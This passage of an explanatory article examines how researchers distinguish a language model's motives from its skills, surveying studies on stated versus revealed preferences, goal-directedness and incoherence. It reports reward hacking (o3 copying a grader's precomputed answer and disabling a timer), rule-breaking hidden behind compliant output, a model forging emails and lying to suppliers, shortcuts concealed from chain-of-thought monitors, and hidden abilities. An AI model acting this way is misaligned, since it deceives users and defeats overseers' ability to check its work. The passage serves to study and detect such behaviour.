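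Some of the mismatches are also debatable. In a scenario about work in India, one model rejected social power but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and hold everyone to deadlines. A manager who dislikes dominating people might do the same. In a scenario about religion in the United States, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to publicly criticise members of its religious group it disagreed with, perhaps because it gave honesty more weight. One of the researchers sorted 7,106 mismatches by possible harm and listed only 480 harms, mostly discrimination.

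The "actions" in this study, such as running a team or criticising a congregation, are also just descriptions that a model picks from a pair. The study therefore compares general statements with more specific ones.

### Having to do the chosen task

Later work borrows the distinction between stated and revealed preferences from economics. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) defines a model's stated preferences as the principles it gives in answer to general questions, and its revealed preferences as the pattern of its decisions in concrete situations. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the size of the difference depends partly on the way researchers ask. If a prompt demands an answer, a model will produce one even when it has no preference, and that answer need not match what the model does later.

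*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) gets closer to real behaviour by giving 20 models from ten providers a choice between tasks and making them perform the one they chose. All 20 had similar preferences over questions and over tasks from various occupations. Random choices would be unlikely to produce this agreement, so the method seems to measure something real. But the agreement could come from a shared preference for easy tasks rather than a shared value.

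Revealed preferences can also mislead when competence is in doubt, because inferring what people want from what they choose assumes that they understand their options. If a devoted neighbour kills a cactus by watering it every day, their choices would suggest that they wanted it dead, and their stated aim would be the better guide.

### Cheating and saying so

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a sharper conflict between what a model says and what it does, in tests of programming and AI research. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and the scoring system compared the program's output with a known correct answer. The program o3 wrote searched the scoring system for the answer that system had already computed, and returned it. The program also disabled the synchronisation that the timer relied on, so it appeared almost infinitely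 fast.

METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time. Unlike the CoastRunners agent, which had no information about its designers' intentions, o3 could evidently recognize what the user intended. On some other tasks, however, o3 consistently answered that its exploit was what the user wanted.

On one task, METR asked o3 to solve the problem in the intended way or not to cheat, but the model still planned to cheat in most of 20 attempts with each prompt. It did so in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. Human testers earned more for higher scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. METR concluded that the models understood the users' goals but didn't share them, though it acknowledged that the models might have treated the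 tasks as games in which unconventional solutions were allowed.

Some of o3's statements were much better evidence than others. Models claim that they would never exploit a test because their training made them safe, but this predicted their behavior poorly. The ten answers of "no" were correct, but they were about what the user wanted, not what o3 wanted. o3's most informative statements were those it made while cheating. In a comment in its program, it wrote that the program would return the precomputed answer if it could find it. OpenAI ran METR's classifier on o3's hidden reasoning from 2,752 queries and shared a small selection. In the examples METR examined, the reasoning closely matched what the model had openly said about its method.

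Smaller tests found similar behaviour. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* compared five models and found that o3 cheated the most, often after being told not to. In *Is Gemini 3 scheming in the wild*, an agent built from an official tutorial recognised an explicit rule in its reasoning and broke it in 80% of runs. Other models did so in 65% to 100% of runs. The agent's final output looked compliant, which would have misled a user who read only that.

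Some newer models cheat much less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a benchmark of 25 scenarios by Gray Swan, a security startup. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. Several others, including Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated at least 10% of the time. Even the low rates add up when an agent often has the opportunity to cheat. If the opportunities are independent, GPT-6.2 Astra has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 of them, and the two Claude models each have a 98% chance.

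These figures aren't directly comparable with the o3 results, which come from different tasks. METR also warned in 2025 that if blatant cheating disappeared, testers should look more closely, because developers might have taught models to cheat less visibly.

A model that deceives others can still state its motives openly in its reasoning, which can make the reasoning a better guide to those motives than its messages. The Russian news report *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini 4 Argon came third in Andon Labs' simulated vending business. It forged confirmation emails, lied to suppliers and refused refunds for defective goods. In its reasoning, it decided to ignore one customer's refund request because paying would reduce its balance and final score.

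### A penalty that fell on the reasoning

Written reasoning may stop being candid once training rewards or punishes what it contains. This happened by accident at Google, where a penalty for shortcuts also fell on a model's written reasoning during one training run. The run was small and not part of any production model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses it to estimate the effect of such training. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

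- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training.
- Features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Despite the fall of 61%, the number of shortcuts may have risen. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to that number, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and did not mention about 11. At the end, it mentioned about 80 of the 126 and did not mention about 46. Mentioned shortcuts would then have fallen by only a tenth, while unmentioned ones would have quadrupled.

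A small example shows why such a penalty changes the statement more surely than the act. Suppose a model attempts a task eight times:

- Three attempts take a shortcut and mention it. The grader can read the reasoning, so it gives them no reward.
- Two attempts take the same shortcut silently. The grader misses it and rewards them.
- Three attempts are honest. Two succeed and earn a reward, and one fails.

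Four attempts therefore earn a reward and four don't. Under GRPO, the push on a behavior is its frequency among the successes minus its frequency among the failures. For mentioning the shortcut, this is 0/4 − 3/4 = −0.75. For taking it, the push is only 2/4 − 3/4 = −0.25, because two attempts took the shortcut without mentioning it and succeeded, so training discourages mentioning the shortcut three times as strongly as taking it.

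Once the mentions disappear, the penalty has no effect. A later group might contain two silent shortcuts, two honest successes and four honest failures. Two of the four rewarded attempts take the shortcut and none of the four unrewarded ones do, so taking it scores 2/4 − 0/4 = +0.5 and training strengthens it. Mentioning the shortcut scores zero because no attempt does it, and nothing in the training brings the mentions back.

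A model that can take the shortcut without writing about it loses no reward by leaving out the mention, whereas giving up the shortcut means losing the reward whenever an honest attempt would have failed. The model in Google's run also took one in nine of its shortcuts silently at the start, so training could reinforce silent shortcuts from then on.

According to the passage Cheng quotes, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without visible thoughts. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in shortcuts, which might have become more common anyway because they earned rewards. The written reasoning was a measure of the model's aims until the penalty made it a target, as in Goodhart's law.

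Google's stated policy, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning (their "chain of thought", or CoT). Accidental training of this kind is not unique to Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that, after such training, people may see a model behave badly, find nothing suspicious in its reasoning, and wrongly conclude that it didn't mean to, mistaking a deliberate act for a lack of competence.

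A model's stated reasoning can also fail to match its behaviour when training doesn't penalise mentioning shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a model that was trained with a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and that learned to cheat while its reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem. This may be because the original model would have written that kind of reasoning, so keeping it reduced the penalty.

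Siegel and Turpin's *Beyond the Black Box* describes an experiment at the company Scale in which training made models' statements more honest but did not stop them from exploiting hints for reward. Each prompt contained a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and following it earned a reward even if it was wrong. Ordinary models followed the hints and invented reasons for their answers. Models trained to acknowledge the hints also learned to exploit them, but almost always said so.

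### Why word and deed might differ

Suppose a model says it wants to write working software and then delivers a program that merely passes the tests. There are at least four possible explanations, and different observations would favour each:

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| It has no motive to write working software | It makes no effort to do so even when it has the skill, the effort is small and no other aim competes |
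| It has the motive, but another one is stronger | It writes working software when cheating doesn't pay, and cheats more often as the reward for cheating rises |
| It has the motive but lacks the skill | It fails even when no shortcut is available, and succeeds when it gets help with the difficult part |
| Its statement never tracked its motive | Training changes what it aims at without changing what it says, or changes what it says without changing what it aims at |

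A model can misreport its motive whether or not it has any of the other three problems. If it aimed only to pass the tests and did so, its actions match its motive and only its report is wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo's almost unrelated answers and the experiment at Scale both show that inaccurate reports are common enough to check for first.

o3's behaviour fits a stronger competing motive fairly well. It cheated in only 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but more than 43 times as often on another set. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring program there, which made cheating easier and may have prompted the idea. If o3 had no wish at all to do what users intended, one might expect more cheating on the first set, unless opportunities were rare. The version of Claude that Anthropic trained on bad environments is a clearer case, since, according to Astral Codex Ten,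 its refusals gave way when a grader was in view.

Lack of skill may also have contributed to o3's cheating, since METR notes that the tasks with more cheating may have been harder. A model that aims both to please the user and to get a high score can do both if it can write a fast program. If it can't, it has to choose. The same two aims would then lead to honest work on easy tasks and cheating on hard ones.

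Claudius, the shopkeeping agent, is the most likely example of a model that had the motive but lacked the skill, at least in the case of the made-up account. A model that reasons correctly and then makes the wrong move can look the same from outside, since it also says the right thing, means it and still fails.

### What statements are still good for

Behaviour alone is often even more ambiguous than a statement. thezvi quotes Argon's reasoning about whether to hijack a compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run. Argon decided against it because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. The model's action looks honest by itself, but its stated reason suggests that it might act differently if it didn't expect anyone to write about it.

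*CoT Monitoring*, published by OpenAI in 2025, also found that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective at catching cheating than watching only its actions and outputs. A weaker model could monitor a stronger one, as GPT-4o did with o3-mini. Shah and Farquhar wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team's work at Google DeepMind had helped move the field away from the belief that written reasoning is often unfaithful.

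A model's written reasoning is most trustworthy when the model needs it to do the task. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes tests in which models received clues to the answer. If a model could use a clue only by reasoning about it in writing, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that the model had used it. But a model can follow a simple clue, such as a professor's opinion, without writing anything about it. According to thezvi, Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when motivated to, but it then does worse on hard tasks.

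This protection may weaken as models improve, because they will be able to do more without writing anything down. OpenAI has studied "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how people might be grading or overseeing it, and warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in the model's written text as training continues.

An admission is therefore better evidence than silence. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 10% of its attempts, and its reasoning wrongly suggests a shortcut in 1% of the others. At the admission rate from the start of Google's run, an attempt has a 91% chance of containing a shortcut if the reasoning mentions one and a 1.2% chance if it doesn't. At the rate from the end, after the penalty had made admissions less frequent, those chances are 88% and 3.9%.

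## Telling a missing motive from a missing skill

If researchers can't determine a model's goal from its statements, they have to look at its behavior. But when the model fails to achieve an outcome, they may be unable to tell whether it lacked the motive or the skill, and observing more failures may not help.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the problem, looking for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. One hope behind the method is that machines could learn what people want by watching them, so that nobody has to write the reward by hand.

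The inference needs an assumption about how well the agent chooses. The simplest assumption is that it always takes the best action. A common alternative, noisy rationality, is that the agent takes action *a* in state *s* with a probability that grows with the action's value:

*P*(*a* | *s*) ∝ e^*Q*(*s*, *a*)

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally afterwards. An action with a *Q* one unit higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, so the agent often makes small mistakes but rarely makes large ones.

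People make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. An algorithm that assumes all mistakes are random can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who wanted to finish late.

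Some uncertainty about the reward is harmless, such as whether every reward is doubled, because that doesn't change which action is best. Other uncertainty disappears when the observer sees the agent in more environments. For example, when researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, they found that the agent had learned to run to the right. Uncertainty about the agent's skill is harder to remove.

### A theorem about goals and planners

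Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function *R*, which represents what the agent wants, paired with a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, biases and blunders. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*).

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof is to choose a planner that returns that policy whatever reward it receives. So even an observer who could predict every action the agent would ever take could not rule out any goal from those actions alone.

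Suppose an agent stands at a fork with a door on the left and a dead end on the right, and always goes left. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for the door | Reward for the dead end | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: picks the highest reward | +1 | −1 | Left |
| Perverse: picks the lowest reward | −1 | +1 | Left |
| Indifferent: follows a fixed rule and ignores reward | 0 | 0 | Left |

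Moving the door to the right doesn't help tell the planners apart. If the agent now goes right, its behavior still fits the good planner with a reward at the door and the perverse planner with a penalty there. It also fits the indifferent planner, as long as that planner's fixed rule includes going right in this situation.

The same problem arises when the agent fails. If it walks into the dead end, it may have been aiming for the door but chosen its actions badly, or it may have skillfully reached the dead end it was aiming for.

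Acting on a wrong account of an agent's motive and skill can be harmful. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result about anyone who tries to serve an agent without knowing its reward function. For any policy the helper adopts, there is some reward function under which the helper's loss is at least half the worst loss that any policy could cause under any reward function.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle the matter

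Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several theories fit the same data, isn't enough to infer an agent's goal and skill from its behavior. Each explanation pairs a reward function with a planner that turns it into a policy. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any pair that fits must be able to produce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The indifferent pair, whose planner ignores the reward, needs only the policy and a few extra symbols, so it is close to the minimum. The perverse pair, which reverses the reward and has a planner that minimizes it, is about as complex as the good one, because an instruction to pick the lowest number is about as short as an instruction to pick the highest.

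They also argue that the pair a sensible person would choose is more complex than these, because it has to specify which of the agent's quirks are mistakes. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for something. Most of us would call that a bias, but we wouldn't say the same of paying more for chocolate that tastes better. The policy includes both habits without marking either as an error. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, not a theorem.

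Critics have focused on the conjecture. They reply that a sensible pair may be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, which is also complicated. They also think the argument proves too much. A physicist could describe the universe with no laws and a complete list of events, yet simplicity seems to guide physicists to real laws.

The usual answer is that physicists mainly want to predict events, and that an observer who only wants to predict an agent needs just its policy, without dividing it into a goal and a degree of skill. Critics respond that physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, which they can't learn from a list of events.

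The critics are right that the conjecture has not been proved. But their replies work less well against the perverse pair, because its description is barely longer than the good pair's, even if the good pair is the simplest of all.

The theorem applies to an observer who has only the agent's behaviour, and researchers who study AI systems usually have more. For example, AlphaZero's games perfectly fit the description of a player that is trying to lose but is hopeless at it. We reject that description because we know that AlphaZero's training rewarded winning and that it improved as training went on.

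### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about goals or rationality, which observation alone can't supply. Shah and colleagues tested some candidates. They first assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. That rules out some strange planners, but not one that pursues the opposite of its reward in every task. So they also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer already knows its goal in some of the tasks.

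They simulated 12 kinds of agent moving around small grids, some with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. A neural network learned how each agent planned and then inferred what it wanted. To score an inference, the researchers calculated how much real reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goal:

| What the method assumed about the agent | Share of the maximum reward |
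|---|---|
| Always optimal | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Planning style learned from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Planning style learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Planning style learned, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last method failed completely at finding goals but was the best of the five at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72% of an optimal agent's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. A description of an agent can therefore predict its actions well but be almost useless for identifying its goals.

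Learning how an agent plans can make the recovered reward less accurate. For an optimal agent, the methods that used a neural network as the planner recovered about 87% of the reward, while an exact planning algorithm recovered 98%. Shah and colleagues also tested only simulated agents, whose biases were simpler than those of real people.

Assuming that an agent is close to optimal doesn't help much in finding out whether it lacks skill. Knowing its goal in some tasks is more promising, because researchers can give a language model a simple task and measure its skill by how well it does, provided that it tries.

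### Goal-directedness relative to ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built a measure of goal-directedness on this idea:

(actual return − random return) / (return with full use of ability − random return)

The return is the total reward for the task. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than chance, and 1 means it did as well as its abilities allow. A negative score means it did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

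In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. With four blocks to choose from, two picked at random make a tower of 15.0 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.0 cm. Suppose a model has the ability to find the two tallest every time, but its towers average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is

(16.2 − 15.0) / (17.0 − 15.0) = 0.6

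A second model might measure blocks so badly that 16.2 cm is the best it can do. It would score 1 for the same towers, because it has no unused ability. Shimi's "focus" was also meant to give credit to an unskilled player that tries, but the newer measure compares results instead of policies and adjusts for each agent's ability.

The researchers set four tasks:

- **Information gathering:** Build the tallest two-block tower. The model doesn't know the heights but can measure any block as often as it likes.
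- **Cognitive effort:** Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible. With five blocks, there are 15 ways to do this.
- **Plan and execute:** Work out the same division and then build it move by move. One move in five goes wrong at random, and now and then an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia interrupts the work.
- **Combined:** Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

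A measurement typically has an error of 10% of the block's height, so averaging repeated measurements improves accuracy. If one block is 9 cm high and another 8 cm, measuring each once puts them in the wrong order 20% of the time. Averaging nine measurements of each reduces this to less than 1%.

To estimate what a model could do, the researchers tested it on each part of a task separately. For the two-block tower, they asked it to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations. In each one, they added errors drawn from this record to the true heights of a set of blocks, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest and recorded how tall they really were. The average was their estimate of the return the model would get if it fully used its ability. For the other tasks, they also tested how many divisions a model could think of, how accurately it evaluated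 them, whether it picked the best one and whether it could build a given design.

### What the block towers showed

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, none of which reasoned at length before answering. (They tried some that did, but those often made up the environment's replies.) Each model attempted each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

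Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, most noticeably when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They scored so near 1 on the information-gathering and combined tasks that the researchers couldn't be certain they fell short. Several models scored 1 on cognitive effort.

The score compared each model's performance with what its separate skills predicted. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on it because they did about as well as predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost perfect at building a design they had been given, yet did no better than the others on the plan-and-execute task.

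Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but went ahead "for now". It built worse towers than it could have.

Taking fewer measurements is sometimes sensible. In another run, the same model measured all four blocks once, saw that two were clearly taller, and measured only those two again. It found the best tower with ten measurements. The researchers acknowledge that a model might have good reason to measure less, but point out that most models also failed to find the best arrangement.

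The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something general about a model. Two other tests gave similar rankings, with a few exceptions. In one, a tower of up to 15 blocks collapsed partway through, and the researchers recorded how much of it the model rebuilt. In the other, they counted how many times a model measured a single block when nothing required it to stop. That count can be misleading because weaker models sometimes get stuck repeating the same action.

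Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers in the information-gathering task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below its estimated ability. This is hard to reconcile with the main result, in which the same model used nearly all of its ability, so the size of its shortfall is uncertain.

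### Whether the parts add up to the whole

The measure assumes that a model which can do each part of a task could do the whole task if it tried. This assumption could fail if models get worse as the text they are given grows longer. Everitt and colleagues checked this with the Gemini models by asking for the height of each block in turn, without clearing the earlier conversation, and then asking for the tower. The models generally did better this way than when given the whole task at once, even though the text was at least as long. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some conditions, so text length may explain part of its shortfall.

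Even after this check, an agent that cares about the result could still score low because it judges poorly where effort is needed. When the researchers led a model through the steps, they also decided for it that each block deserved a careful measurement. A model working alone has to decide this itself, and deciding well takes skill. The researchers found in their records that the models almost always had the right general approach, but in three of the four tasks some needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best one.

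A model may also put too little effort into the separate parts, which would hide some of its ability and raise its score. If the first model's estimated best were 16.6 cm instead of 17.0 cm, its score would rise from 0.6 to 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. A model that held back equally on every test could score 1.

The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers often train models to be brief and to finish promptly, and a model that measures each block once may be following that training. Everitt and colleagues note that people and animals also weigh an explicit goal against background goals such as saving energy. A score of 0.6 could therefore reflect either a weak motive or a strong one that competes with another goal.

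All eight models are well out of date, so the results are more useful for demonstrating the method than for describing current agents.

### Recognising a better answer

Researchers can also test ability by checking whether a model recognizes good work. When a reply leaves out something important, the text doesn't show whether the model couldn't provide it or didn't choose to. *DistressBench* (2026) therefore tested 22 models on pairs of finished replies to people in crisis, with only one reply in each pair meeting a given criterion.

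In 85% of the failures, weighted by importance, the model could apply the criterion correctly when told about it, but did not prefer the reply that met it when not told. Only 4% were cases where the model could not tell the two replies apart. This looks like strong evidence that the models lacked the preference rather than the skill.

But recognising a good reply is easier than writing one. When the researchers gave a model its own account of what was missing, the resulting reply met the criterion only 53% of the time. The 85% therefore includes many cases in which the model may have lacked the skill to write the better reply.

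### Looking at beliefs as well as behaviour

An agent may also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. Someone who walks towards an exit that closed last week has a motive and a plan, but doesn't know that the exit is closed. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to identify such cases by both testing a model's behaviour and probing its internal activations. They had gpt-oss-20b, the model from the belief-action study, navigate to a goal square through grids drawn in text.

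The first test changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting, rotating or transposing them, or by swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. If the model merely had a habit of moving in certain directions, at least some of the changes should have affected its performance.

The next experiment added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, so the key was useless, it still picked the key up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Many wrong moves would head towards the key by chance, so the 75% is less striking than it looks. In a third set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67% of the time.

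The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training text. Getting the key may have been a minor competing goal, which would be a fault of motive, or the model may have wrongly thought it needed the key, which would be a fault of competence. The moves are the same in both cases.

To see how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct it from the model's activations. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but often missed walls. They then worked out the best move on each reconstructed map and compared it with the move the model made.

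On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The share was 88% in grids with few walls and 37% in the densest mazes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial fraction of the failures came from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

One result counts against this reading. The model chose the best move for the real grid 87% of the time, but the best move for the reconstructed grid only 83% of the time. An accurate reconstruction of the model's beliefs should predict its moves at least as well as the real grid does. The researchers attribute the gap to the probe reducing a blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate positions, the match rate rose above the rate for the real grid, but extra candidates also make any move more likely to count as right.

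The evidence that the model uses these internal maps is also weak. The researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or goal had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. The belief-action study had the same weakness. The grid study also covers only one model and one kind of task, in which the agent can see everything. The researchers avoided grids with hidden areas because even leading models did so badly on them that a lack of skill would have obscured everything else.

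### Changing the incentive

Another test changes what the agent stands to gain while keeping the task equally hard. An improvement shows that the agent already had the skill. Suppose the owner of the houseplants offers each neighbour $100 for every plant that survives. The professional gardener, who didn't care before, now keeps them all alive. The devoted neighbour still kills the cactus by overwatering it, because the reward doesn't improve their knowledge of plants.

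If an agent does not improve when offered an incentive, the result is harder to interpret. The agent may lack the skill, it may already have been doing its best, or the incentive may not affect it. A language model has no obvious use for $100, so researchers have to find something it does respond to. The contrastive-belief experiment used the grader's approval, and the late snapshot of o3 responded strongly.

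The incentive must not hint at how to succeed. Telling a model that accuracy matters changes the incentive, but telling it to measure each block five times also gives it a method. The encouragement in the block-tower study, "really go for it", meets this requirement fairly well because it contains no advice about blocks. A control that changes the wording or layout but not the incentive is also useful, because language models sometimes respond to details that shouldn't matter. The rotated grids were this kind of control for navigation.

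Psychologists use a related method with people. They keep the reward the same but require more work for it each time, and record when the person gives up. If the person is able to do the work, the point where they stop shows how much effort the reward is worth to them.

### Brief training

Brief training can show whether a model already had an ability. If it knows how to do a task but doesn't do it, a few examples should be enough to change that, whereas learning a new ability should take many more.

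Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turned this into a measurement. As a model trains on a series of examples, each correct answer surprises it to some degree, and one can measure the surprise in bits. Subtract the surprise that remains on new examples once training is over, and add up the differences:

EDL = Σᵢ [ℓᵢ − *L*_final]

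Here ℓᵢ is the surprise at example *i* just before the model learns from it, and *L*_final is the average surprise on new examples after training. The total, called excess description length, estimates how much useful information the model took from the training data.

Suppose two models both start by guessing on four-option questions, so each answer carries 2 bits of surprise, and both end up perfect. The first gets everything right after one example, so its surprise over training totals 2 bits. The second model's surprise falls steadily to zero over 1,000 examples, for a total of about 1,000 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the first model almost certainly had the ability already.

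Experiments support the distinction. *Bits That Count* found that bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes took only a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full training.

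A fast improvement can still mislead, because the model may have learned only the format of the answers. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that answers in full sentences scores zero if the grading program expects a letter. After a few examples teach it to answer with a letter, it scores 25% by guessing, which doesn't reveal any hidden ability.

Researchers have also tested the method on models they had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, found that a few good demonstrations often restored the ability in full. In *The Elicitation Game*, brief training worked better than giving examples in the prompt or editing the model's activations. But training needs good demonstrations, which people may be unable to provide when a model's hidden ability exceeds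 their own.

Finding a hidden ability doesn't prove that a motive was missing, because the model may have misunderstood what people wanted. Brief training might also change the motive, so it is most informative when combined with a change of incentive. If both improve the model's performance, it probably wasn't trying hard enough before. If a few training examples help but no incentive does, the model may have an ability that it can't use just by trying, like someone who can sing a whole song only after hearing the first line. If neither helps, a missing skill is the most likely explanation.

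## Whether failures show a wrong aim or no steady aim, and what that means for risk

Researchers can also learn about a failure by having the model attempt the same task many times. Failing the same way each time suggests a steady cause, perhaps a wrong aim or a wrong belief about the task, while failing in different ways may mean the model has no steady aim. This matters for AI safety because an agent that reliably pursues a wrong aim can do a different kind of damage from one that fails at random.

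### Bias and variance

Statisticians split the average squared error of a set of attempts into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average attempt and the right answer. Variance measures how widely the attempts scatter around their own average. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides the error in AI failures into bias and variance, and defines incoherence as variance divided by total error.

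Suppose a plant needs 100 millilitres of water a week, and three neighbours get the amount wrong in different ways:

| Amount given (ml) | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 every week | 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 or 120, equally often | 110 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

If the target is 100, the neighbour who always gives 110 and the one who alternates between 90 and 110 are both off by 10 every week. Only the share of their error that comes from variance distinguishes them.

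For programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded which of a task's tests each attempt passed. If a model passes a test with probability *p*, its error on that test is 1 − *p*, of which (1 − *p*)² is bias and *p*(1 − *p*) is variance. Incoherence on a single test is therefore *p*. A model that fails one of four tests on every attempt has an incoherence of 0 if it always fails the same test, and 0.75 if it fails a random one each time.

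For multiple-choice questions they used a version based on probabilities. If *f*(*y*) is the probability that an attempt gives to the right answer *y*, then

E[−log *f*(*y*)] = −log *f̄*(*y*) + E[*D*(*f̄* ‖ *f*)]

The left side is the error. On the right, *f̄* is a kind of average attempt, found by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling. The first term on the right corresponds to bias², and the second is the variance, which measures how far single attempts differ from *f̄*. If a model choosing between two options gives the right one a probability of 90% in one attempt and 10% in the next, its error is 1.20, made up of 0.69 bias and 0.51 variance, so its incoherence is 0.42.

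### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, and they usually ran each question at least 30 times. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, real software repairs, and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

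On all of these tasks, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The Qwen3 models all showed nearly the same increase on the science questions, although the larger ones got more answers right. Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently in nearly every attempt.

Harder tasks can lead to more mistakes without leading to more variance. A test that a model never passes counts entirely as bias, so on the programming tasks, greater difficulty alone could have made the errors look more coherent. This weakens one commenter's objection that the result is trivial because harder tasks take longer and lead to more mistakes.

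The researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. Both halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts were much more incoherent, so the question's difficulty can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes incoherence, since a model may reason for longer because it is already confused. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which also suggests that length alone is not the cause.

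Averaging several attempts helped more. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, while bias stayed the same. If bias and variance start out equal, averaging 32 attempts reduces incoherence from 50% to 3%. But averaging can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

### Mixed results on model size

Larger models made fewer errors, but their errors weren't consistently more or less coherent than those of smaller models. Among the Qwen3 models, incoherence fell with model size on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the researchers describe that trend as noisy.

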